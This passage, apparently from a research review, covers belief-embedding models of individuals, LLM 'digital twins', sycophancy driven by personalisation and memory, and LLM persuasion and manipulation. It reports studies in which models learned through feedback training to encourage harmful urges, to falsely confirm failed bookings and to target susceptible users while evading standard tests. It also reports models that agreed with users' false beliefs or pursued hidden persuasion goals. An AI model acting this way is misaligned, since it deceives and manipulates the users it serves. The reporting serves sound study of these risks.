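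Kim and Lee ran a related check with trained vectors. They removed whole blocks of questions on one theme from a year's survey, rather than single questions, so respondents' vectors could not draw on their other answers in that block. The predicted national averages were within three points of the real ones 52.1 percent of the time, about as often as when single questions were missing. This is encouraging, but people in other years had still answered those questions, and a national average can be right even if many individual predictions are wrong.

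### A map of beliefs

The experiments with prompts rely on whatever links between opinions a language model has already learned from text. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these links directly, using about 192,000 votes by 40,280 Debate.org users on nearly 60,000 propositions. Their study, *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, was later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

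The software turned each vote into a statement, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified." Sentence-BERT, a language model, then represented each statement as a vector of 768 numbers. At first, these vectors reflected only the meaning of the words. Further training moved the vectors of statements closer together if the same people tended to endorse them.

Each training example was a triplet of statements. The anchor, a, could be any statement. The positive, p, was another statement endorsed by someone who had endorsed the anchor. The negative, n, was either the anchor's opposite or a statement endorsed by someone who held that opposite view. Pairs of statements that many users shared were more likely to appear as anchor and positive. Training on about 1.35 million triplets minimised

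L = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 5, 0)

‖a − p‖ is the distance between the anchor and the positive. Suppose the anchor is support for public railways, the positive is support for public water companies, and the negative is opposition to public railways. If the positive is 8 from the anchor and the negative is 10, then with a margin of 5 the loss is 8 − 10 + 5 = 3. Training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away, until the negative is at least 5 further from the anchor than the positive.

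A person's vector is the average of the statements they have endorsed:

u = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

To predict Ruth's view of a new proposition, the software places the "I agree" and "I disagree" versions in the space and chooses the one nearer to her. This works without training a vector for her or collecting votes on the proposition.

The map reflects some real divisions. Statements about God, abortion and gay marriage each form two clusters. After the further training, the direction in which statements vary most also separates Democrats from Republicans and Christians from atheists, which it did not clearly do before. Across 48 controversial issues, the distance between supporters and opponents correlated at 0.63 with how strongly the issue divided the parties.

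Predictions for individuals were much weaker. On debates left out of training, the method predicted the correct side 59.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for Sentence-BERT without the further training and 53.2 percent for always choosing the more common side. The links between beliefs also generalised poorly to new debates. The trained model placed the positive statement closer than the negative in 95 percent of the training triplets, but in only 67 percent of those from new debates.

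Averaging may be one reason. If Ruth's support for public railways is at (−4, 0) and her opposition to immigration is at (4, 0), her average is (0, 0), and the vector doesn't show that she has strong views on either. Lee and colleagues did find that predictions were less accurate for people whose statements were widely scattered.

The map can, however, indicate when a prediction is likely to be right. Lee and colleagues calculated

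d* = (distance to the further statement − distance to the nearer one) / distance to the nearer one

If the two statements are at distances of 12 and 10, d* is 0.2. People chose the nearer statement about half the time when d* was close to 0, and almost always when it was around 1.5. Lee and colleagues call d* "relative dissonance" and connect it to the theory that people avoid the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. But they calculated the distances from records of which opinions people hold together, and did not measure discomfort.

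### Whose opinions are harder to predict

Kim and Lee's model is less accurate for some groups than for others. The table gives the AUC of the Alpaca-based model and of matrix factorisation on skipped answers.

| Group | Vectors with Alpaca | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Graduate degree | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Lowest of five income groups | 0.855 | 0.842 |
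| Highest of five income groups | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Black | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| White | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Political independents | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| Strong Democrats | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Strong Republicans | 0.876 | 0.863 |

People with graduate degrees also tend to earn more. After Kim and Lee adjusted for other characteristics, in the test with questions missing from a whole year, a graduate degree was associated with an increase of 0.028, and being in the highest income group with an increase of 0.013.

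The gaps between groups are almost the same size with matrix factorisation, which uses no text, as with the language model. For education, the gap is 0.037 with matrix factorisation and 0.035 with the language model. This suggests that the gaps are not mainly due to language models learning from text that may under-represent poorer people and minorities. Kim and Lee conclude that the groups probably differ in how closely their opinions fit together, which agrees with Converse's account of belief systems.

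This comparison leaves some other explanations open. Both methods could do worse for groups with few members in the survey, and only about 14 percent of respondents are Black. Group size can't explain the education gap, though, because the survey has more than twice as many people who did not finish high school as people with graduate degrees. Respondents with less education might also misunderstand more questions, and their errors would look much like loosely organised beliefs.

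Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by party, religion or gender. Those comparisons didn't cover education, income or race. People who choose to debate online may also have more organised opinions than the general public.

In the PRIMEX results, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate for people who see the world as good when the prompt contained only demographics (a correlation of 0.15). The correlation fell to 0.06 when the prompt also contained their opinions, explanations and worldview, so better information about individuals can reduce such gaps in accuracy.

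Kim and Lee's model correctly estimates which groups have more varied opinions, but it understates the variety within most of them, probably in part because its predictions are cautious. Suppose half of a group agrees with a statement and half disagrees, with agreement coded as 1 and disagreement as 0. A cautious model might give the first half a 0.7 probability of agreeing and the second half 0.3. These predictions put everyone on the correct side, but their standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the real answers.

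### When people change

These experiments provide very little evidence on whether a vector stays accurate as a person changes. The General Social Survey draws a new sample for each round, so Kim and Lee trained and tested each vector on one person's answers from a single round.

The model still predicts answers well after society has changed. For questions last asked at least eight years earlier, the AUC was 0.855, about the same as for questions asked more recently. But the people in this test were new respondents, whose vectors came from their current answers. A vector learned from someone's answers in 2018 might predict their answers in 2026 much less well.

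Malone and colleagues came closer to the right test by using each person's oldest stances to predict their newest. However, they didn't measure whether accuracy fell as the time gap grew, so we can't tell whether wrong predictions came from people changing their minds or from ordinary errors. Lee and colleagues treated the map as fixed and left its changes over time to later research.

Researchers could test the vectors directly with surveys that return to the same people, like the vaccination survey that Rezvani and colleagues used. They could learn a vector from the early rounds and check its predictions against each later round. They would need to compare the vector's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers, since Converse's respondents often changed sides between interviews. Worldview may be a steadier guide, as Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues cite research that found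 it stable over time.

### Writing style and views

Vectors learned from survey answers or votes can't encode a person's writing style along with their opinions. They may still reflect habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree with any statement.

The problem is more serious for vectors learned from writing, such as Cho and Cheong's. Researchers could test whether such a vector captures Ruth's views by using it to steer a model, asking the model about public railways and comparing the reply with her survey answer. They should choose subjects she hasn't written about, and repeat the test with the vector of someone who writes like her but disagrees with her. Cho and Cheong tested personality instead, and the other systems that learn from people's writing were tested mainly on tasks such as product reviews and everyday preferences.

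Style and belief also overlap. In PRIMEX, the people who believed least in an "alive" world wrote explanations 59 percent longer than those who believed in it most. Length could help a model guess someone's worldview, although it isn't itself an opinion. Removing everything to do with style from a vector might therefore remove some information about beliefs too.

### Simulated respondents

Survey companies have begun to offer "digital twins", language models that answer questions in place of real people. These usually work from a written description of the person, so they show how well a model can do without a trained vector. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four experiments by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result.

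In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini received the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was only about four points off because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. It misclassified about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of him as supporters.

The second experiment added each person's voting history and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, and used the newer GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step. Predictions of how people would vote in the 2026 midterm elections improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse. The third experiment covered 52 questions on subjects from health care to technology, and the average error was 14.5 points.

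Morris and colleagues built 1,000 artificial people from census records and gave them political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 real interviews. They then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points, with 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 12.8 for awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Errors were larger within the parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model made both groups look too evenly divided. About 3.6 points of the overall error were already in the estimated attitudes.

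This last experiment used artificial people, so it can't show how well a model predicts a real individual. The second experiment is more relevant to Ruth, though it covered few questions. Other experiments also found that extra information can make predictions worse. Adding worldview to the PRIMEX prompts reduced Mistral's accuracy on familiar subjects from 44.4 to 41.9 percent. Most of the models Malone and colleagues tested got worse when the prompt contained more than 50 earlier stances.

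The type of language model matters too. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to act as assistants, using 59 economics questions from a 2019 survey. In one task, the models answered as individual members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants. In the other, they estimated directly what share of a group would choose each answer.

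The base models were better at answering as individuals. Differences between groups in their answers were about 70 percent as large as in the real survey, while those in the assistants' answers were about twice as large as in the survey. The assistants were generally better at estimating shares.

The assistants' exaggeration seems to conflict with Verasight's result, in which the parties looked too similar. The difference may come from the task, since Verasight asked for probabilities and the other study had its assistants speak in character. If so, an assistant writing as Ruth could turn her support for public railways into a full set of left-wing opinions, even if it would give a sensible estimate of how she would vote.

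### What training the vector changes

An assistant given a written description of Ruth can only estimate how much each detail matters. It may have learned that people who want public railways often welcome immigration, but it hasn't been trained to give that link the right weight for her. Morris and colleagues offer this as the reason more data didn't reliably improve their simulations, and they suggest combining language models with statistical models of survey answers.

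Kim and Lee's system learns the weight of each link from real answers, so irrelevant information should do less harm. Its vectors kept improving up to about 200 answers per person, well past the point where longer lists of stances began to make the prompted models perform worse. The system also reproduced differences between groups well, especially groups defined by politics or education.

The vectors' advantage depends on having many other people's answers to the same questions. For questions that nobody had answered, Kim and Lee's vectors did only slightly better than a chatbot given a short description. On Debate.org, where most new propositions have few or no earlier votes, the trained map of Lee and colleagues had a macro F1 of 59. Phi-4, given a plain list of earlier stances, scored 62, although the two tests used different users and divided the data differently.

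None of these experiments compared text with a trained vector using the same model and the same facts about a person. A fair test would be to give one model a hundred of Ruth's answers, once as text and once as a trained vector, and each time ask it about a subject that none of the answers covers.

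## What happens to facts and disagreement when outputs follow a user's views

A vector that predicts a person's answers well also predicts their mistakes. Suppose Colin believes that vaccines do more harm than good and has often said so online. He asks an assistant fitted to his writing for a curry recipe, then for an argument against compulsory vaccination for nurses, and finally whether the measles vaccine causes autism. His tastes should shape the recipe, and his values can reasonably shape the argument, though not the evidence in it. The measles vaccine does not cause autism, and the assistant should give Colin the same answer it gives everyone else.

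### Why training doesn't separate facts from tastes

Training on Colin's writing minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each word of his posts. One post says that coriander ruins a curry, and another says that the measles vaccine causes autism. If the model gives the last word of each a probability of 0.1, the loss on that word is 2.3 in both cases. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.7 in both. The formula doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, or on whether it expresses a taste or a claim of fact. This is harmless if the model is supposed to write as Colin, but it becomes a problem when an assistant uses the same vector to decide what to tell him.

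Training on Colin's choices between answers has the same gap, and it can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual goal as a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution to that problem has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model agrees with Colin about vaccines in 20 percent of its replies and corrects him in the rest. Colin picks the agreeing reply over the correcting one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward that is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², from 0.25 to 1.85, so the trained model agrees with him in 65 percent of replies. With β at 0.25, it agrees in 93 percent.

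*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people reward agreement in three collections of human choices. It measured how much more often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival than less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter people because raters generally prefer flattery. However, some people may reward agreement much more than average, and a personal reward fitted to one of them would learn that preference without other users' choices to offset it.

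A prefix that depends on the question, as in Latent Personal Memory and TAP-PER, should keep Colin's views on vaccines out of the recipe. But those views are most relevant when he asks about vaccines, so selecting by relevance could make the medical answer worse. *PersistBench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, counts it as a failure when a stored belief improperly influences an answer that should be neutral and factual.

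### Agreement when a model knows who is asking

Most experiments on this question put text about the user into the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree with a particular invented user. Fourteen models answered them with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Agreement counted against a model only if the user's claim needed correcting.

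Giving models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase depends on the profile matching the user. The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34.2 percent of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0 percent of those that showed a lot.

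Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations in which 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked them about ten personal conflicts. In each conflict, users of a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

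With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30 percent of the time. Memory profiles raised its rate by an estimated 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16. The profiles had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Some of the increase may have little to do with the user, because adding unrelated conversations raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that long stretches of maths and science lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points.

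Jain and colleagues also had two models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics, access brought the explanations closer to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate. A good belief vector would give the model a similarly accurate estimate of every user's politics.

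The effects of personalisation may also depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of a user's age, education and personality. The models generally became more emotionally validating, but when giving personal advice they also challenged the user's account of the problem more often. In debates they became more open to the user's position. Longer debates were tested on only one model, which abandoned its position more often when the challenges drew on the user's supposed experience.

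Kelley and Riedl used conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found no change in how often models held the user responsible. One possible reason is that Jain and colleagues presented the memory profiles with an instruction to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction on how to use the description. How a model represents its user can also change which requests it refuses, according to *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*.

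### Remembered mistakes and wrong answers

Judging sycophancy in personal conflicts is partly subjective, but a mistaken belief in memory can also change a model's answers to factual questions. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, asked three models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Accuracy fell in all three models when the remark was included, with the largest drop in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1 to 40.2 percent.

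*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems with leaving the old conversation in the prompt. In its artificial conversations, a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a norm that would excuse an immoral act. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems.

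| What the model received | Science and medicine (%) | Moral questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

GPT-5.2 mostly kept its factual answers the same but shifted its moral judgements towards the user's views. Bensal and colleagues took their moral dilemmas from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so it is hard to read even part of this shift as respect for a user's values.

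The memory systems did worse than the full conversation mainly because they tended to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Across the models tested, the rate with Mem0 was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7 percent) or criticised it (42.1 percent), but it fell to 6.9 percent when the user admitted the mistake. A vector trained only on Colin's posts similarly leaves out the replies that corrected him.

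Whether memory helps or harms depends on what the user believes. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories corrected 72 to 87 percent of the moral answers and roughly 40 percent of the scientific ones.

Personal information can reduce accuracy even when it contains no belief to agree with. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) added preferences to multiple-choice questions, such as a preference for short answers or practical examples. GPT-4.1 then failed 5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Mistral-7B failed 26 percent. These figures leave out any answers that went from wrong to right, so they overstate the net loss. A request for brevity can cut short the reasoning a hard question needs. *PrefDisco* (2025) reports that adapting to preferences made mathematical reasoning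 worse in every model tested, but not social reasoning.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put descriptions of the person asking before factual questions. One question is where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, and one description is of an aspiring shipbroker. They found that such details can make answers less reliable, even though the right answer is the same for everyone.

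### What carries over to learned vectors

A soft prefix acts on the model much as words do, so one that encodes Colin's doubts could plausibly affect answers the way a written profile does. The effect might be stronger, because training adjusts the vector to make the output match what Colin says, whereas a profile describes his views and leaves open how the model should use them. Cho and Cheong's test doesn't show whether either happens, because they scored their model's answers for personality, not accuracy.

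The closest evidence comes from *When Personalization Meets Reality*, in which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of learning personal preferences, including the user vectors of Li and colleagues. To look for side effects, they took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained a separate copy on each user's choices. On two artificial data sets, the copies predicted the users' choices better but did up to 20 percent worse on a standard test of safety and reasoning. On real people's choices between Reddit summaries, the scores barely changed.

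In that test, training changed a whole reward model for each person. A vector attached to a frozen model can change much less, so it may do less damage. The result still shows that a system can get better at predicting someone's approval while getting worse at recognising sound reasoning, without anyone intending it.

### Do people become more closed-minded?

A sycophantic answer matters more if it changes what someone reads or believes. According to Jain and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations, and called this effect a "generative echo chamber". Kelley and Riedl report that Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. Neither finding concerns an assistant with a trained belief vector.

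The students in Jain and colleagues' experiment rated explanations, but nobody measured whether the explanations changed their politics. The experiment found no average effect on what the models wrote, which leaves open whether people's opinions hardened.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in studying this question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, had small language models play students who learned facts from larger ones. The students' final answers were 10.5 percent less accurate on average when the teacher had access to a user's history. But the researchers told the ordinary teacher to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and told the personalised teacher to answer concisely from the chat history. This difference in instructions alone could explain much of the gap.

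A direct test would randomly assign people an assistant with their own belief vector, a stranger's vector or no vector, and compare what they read and their opinions after several weeks. Comparing the first two groups would show whether any effect depends on the assistant sharing the person's views, or whether any slanted assistant has the same effect.

### The case for following a person's views

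An assistant that ignores Colin's views isn't neutral either. As the majority-vote result shows, a shared reward favours whatever most raters prefer, and Gârbacea points out that these raters are disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking. Models tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. Gârbacea argues that averaging people's preferences on politics, risk and morality imposes a particular set of values, and that personalisation respects people's freedom to define their own.

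People may also want help reasoning from premises they already hold. A Catholic deciding about a parent's care at the end of life may want to know what follows from Church teaching, and an assistant that kept questioning whether God exists would be no use. Ruth may want the best case for public railways before a council meeting. Agreeing with such a premise isn't sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme separates religious and value-based claims from claims that evidence can refute.

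Colin's premises are harder to accommodate because one of them is false. An assistant can still tell him what would follow if vaccines were as dangerous as he thinks, provided it also makes clear that they aren't. It can also take his distrust of drug companies seriously and look for evidence that doesn't depend on them. Neither response requires the model to assign a higher probability to his belief.

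Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could create filter bubbles, fix people's values in place and make manipulation easier, and proposes limits that apply to every user. User vectors might also protect minorities less well than their supporters hope. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, one artificial user agreed with the majority on only a third of choices. A reward model trained on that user alone captured these preferences, but the method with user vectors only partly captured them. People in Stray and colleagues' survey largely approved of balanced answers, so respecting someone's politics doesn't always require agreeing with them.

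### Choosing a standard of truth

The proposal to build author vectors into pretraining would handle Colin's beliefs differently. The model would keep a vector for how Colin writes and train a separate one for truthful writing, as if by an author who knows as much as possible. It would use the first when asked what Colin would say about measles, and the second when asked what is true. This addresses the gap in the training objective, because predicting what a person would say and informing that person become different tasks.

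Users could adjust their own version of the truthful vector, so standards of truth could differ between them. Overarching principles would apply to everyone so that these adjustments would not remove the safeguards, but the design alone would not stop every attempt to remove them.

One objection is that a model imitating an all-knowing author may make up more answers. If a user asks how many fingers she is holding behind her back, an all-knowing author would know, so the model makes up a number. It would do better to imitate an author who knows exactly what the model knows.

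Personal standards also need a limit. One user might want only the results of randomised trials, and another might accept weaker studies if the assistant labels them as such. They would get different answers about what we can conclude, but the same account of what each study found. If Colin's standard is to trust only a newsletter that opposes vaccines, choosing the standard amounts to choosing the facts. The overarching principles would have to rule that out, so keeping answers true would depend mostly on them.

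### Can facts and values be kept apart in practice?

Sun and colleagues tried to stop a user's history from distorting facts by adjusting the model's internal state. The history shifts this state from h to h + v. A small classifier uses the shifted state to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a fact. When the risk is high, the software subtracts v. Otherwise, it makes a milder adjustment.

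With Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved chat history, this method raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.4 percent, while accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 35.6 to 34.8 percent. The 8.8 percent figure is so low partly because Sun and colleagues chose factual questions that resembled each user's history. The same method could in principle work with a learned prefix, since the software can run the model with and without the prefix.

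Okite and colleagues used a simpler method that first answers the question without using the preferences, then adapts the answer to them. Among questions Llama-3-70B could answer without preferences, the share of replies that were wrong or badly adapted fell from 9.0 to 6.5 percent.

Both tests used questions that either clearly need the user's history, such as one about the user's own past, or clearly don't, such as one about a film director. Colin's recipe and his question about autism are about as easy to sort. The argument about nurses is harder because it depends on both a value, how much weight to give to freedom over one's own body, and a fact, how far vaccination reduces infections on a ward.

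A reply could contain only true statements but leave out the facts that count against Colin's position. That may be what he wanted if he asked for a one-sided argument. But the omissions would mislead him if he asked whether the policy was a good idea, and checking the reply for false statements would not reveal the problem.

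## Using knowledge of a person's beliefs to persuade or manipulate them

The vector that lets an assistant agree with Colin could also help a company or a campaign change his mind. Whether that would wrong him depends on how they do it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and works only if they hold up when the person thinks them over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

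Suppose a rail company wants Ruth to give up her support for public ownership. Its chatbot could show her that trains on a private line are late less often, and cite a source she can check. Or, if the company knows she relies on her free bus pass, the chatbot could hint without evidence that the government would scrap the pass to pay for the railways. Both messages use knowledge about Ruth, but only the second is manipulative.

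A company is harder to judge if it tells Ruth only true things but secretly picks the ones a model predicts will persuade her. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) judge manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a vulnerability and how closely it is tailored to the person. An influence can count as manipulation without all three. By this standard, the company's secrecy and targeting count against it even if every statement is accurate.

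### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation. An attempt interferes with how someone makes a decision, even if it fails. If it succeeds, the person may also end up with a bad outcome, such as a poor investment. The researchers measured how often a model tried manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. They then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.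 The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

In both versions, the model had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. In one version it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, while in the other it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up.

The model had its largest effects in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake part of their bonus. The instruction to manipulate made a difference only for people who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's position. In public policy, both versions again did better than the cards, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. In health, the manipulative version made more people switch sides than the cards did, while the other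 version was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing view. The health cards were written as focus-group reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate. It also found them in 8.8 percent of replies from the version given only a hidden goal, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. But more manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the model maligned other groups. These are only correlations. If the model appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, fear would look less effective than it is.

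Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of belief, including those that followed a fair argument, so their results measure persuasion in general more than manipulation. Indian participants' results differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers leave highly personalised manipulation to future research.

### Two routes to misuse

An operator, such as a campaign or a seller, could use a model of each person to choose messages that persuade them. The operator could draft several messages, predict how much each would change the person's beliefs in the intended direction, and send the one with the largest predicted effect. A belief vector could supply part of the input to that prediction by estimating the person's current beliefs. Because the operator selects messages by predicted effect, it would send a frightening half-truth instead of a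 sound argument whenever the half-truth was predicted to be more persuasive.

Manipulation can also develop without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer wants satisfied customers and trains an assistant on their approval, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If some customers approve of bad advice, the assistant earns a higher score by giving it to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. They started with a version of Llama that behaved properly in almost every case, and trained it on the ratings over several rounds. It learned several harmful habits:

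- When users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.
- When users were undecided about a risky action, it left out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

In these tests, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in their ratings. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users susceptible in the conversations about harmful urges. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It still learned to treat them differently when the notes didn't say they were gullible.

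Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. A user vector would remove that protection. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate add-on for each user. A shared model has to work out which users are susceptible, but training on one person's approval adjusts that person's add-on directly towards whatever they approve of.

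Williams and colleagues found that the obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

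Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A fault that affects one in fifty users barely changes a score averaged over all of them, and the tests may not include the cues that trigger it.

These experiments involved no real people, and it is unclear how many people would reward such behaviour. The result shows that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of people if the group exists and the model can recognise it.

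### What tailoring can add

To find out how much an operator gains from knowing about individuals, we have to compare tailored messages with the best single message for everyone. Let τᵢ(m) be the number of points by which message m moves person i towards the operator's position. For n people, the most that tailoring can add is

gain = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₘ τᵢ(m) − maxₘ (1/n) Σᵢ τᵢ(m)

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the one message with the highest average effect. Suppose there are two people and two messages.

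| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 3 |
| Colin | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Sending either message to both people moves them by 3 points on average. With perfect tailoring, Ruth gets A and Colin gets B, and the average is 3.5 points, a gain of 0.5.

In practice, an operator has to guess which message suits each person. If the guess is right 70 percent of the time, Ruth moves by 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 points on average and Colin by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The overall average is 3.2, so less than half of the possible gain remains. There is no gain at 50 percent accuracy, and at lower accuracy tailoring does worse than sending everyone the same message.

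Tailoring also adds nothing if the same message works best on everyone. If A moved Colin by 3.5 points instead of 2, the operator should send A to both people, no matter how much it knows about them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that persuasive political messages usually move different groups in similar ways. It also cites a study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting helped, but only on some issues.

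The calculation depends on what would change people's minds, but Kim and Lee trained their vectors on answers about what people believe. A belief vector might show that Ruth almost certainly wants public railways without showing whether an argument about fares or one about safety would move her more. Someone else could give the same survey answers as Ruth and respond to different arguments.

To learn how messages affect people's views, researchers have to assign messages at random and measure views before and after. Even then, they see only how each person responds to the message they received, not how that person would have responded to another one at that moment. They have to estimate that missing response from other people, and a user vector helps only if people with similar vectors also respond similarly to messages.

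### Debates and tailored messages

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 820 people in the US debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

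Compared with human opponents who had no personal details, GPT-4 with the details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26.3 to 161.4). Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3 percent, which could easily be chance. The version published in 2025, with 900 people, has almost the same main result, 81.2 percent, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). That paper also gives GPT-4 a "success rate" of 64.4 percent, which is the odds of 1.81 to 1 written as a probability and doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed nearly two-thirds of people's minds.

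The 81.7 percent includes both the effect of tailoring and the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives odds about 1.5 times as high for GPT-4 with personal details as without them. This estimate is very uncertain because each of these conditions had only 150 debates. People who received their opponent's details gained no significant advantage from them.

Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and general political messages, all short and written by GPT-4. The tailored messages used up to nine of the reader's personal and political attributes, and some readers received a message based on the wrong attributes. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved people's views, compared with a control group.

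| Issue | Wrong attributes | Right attributes | Best general message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

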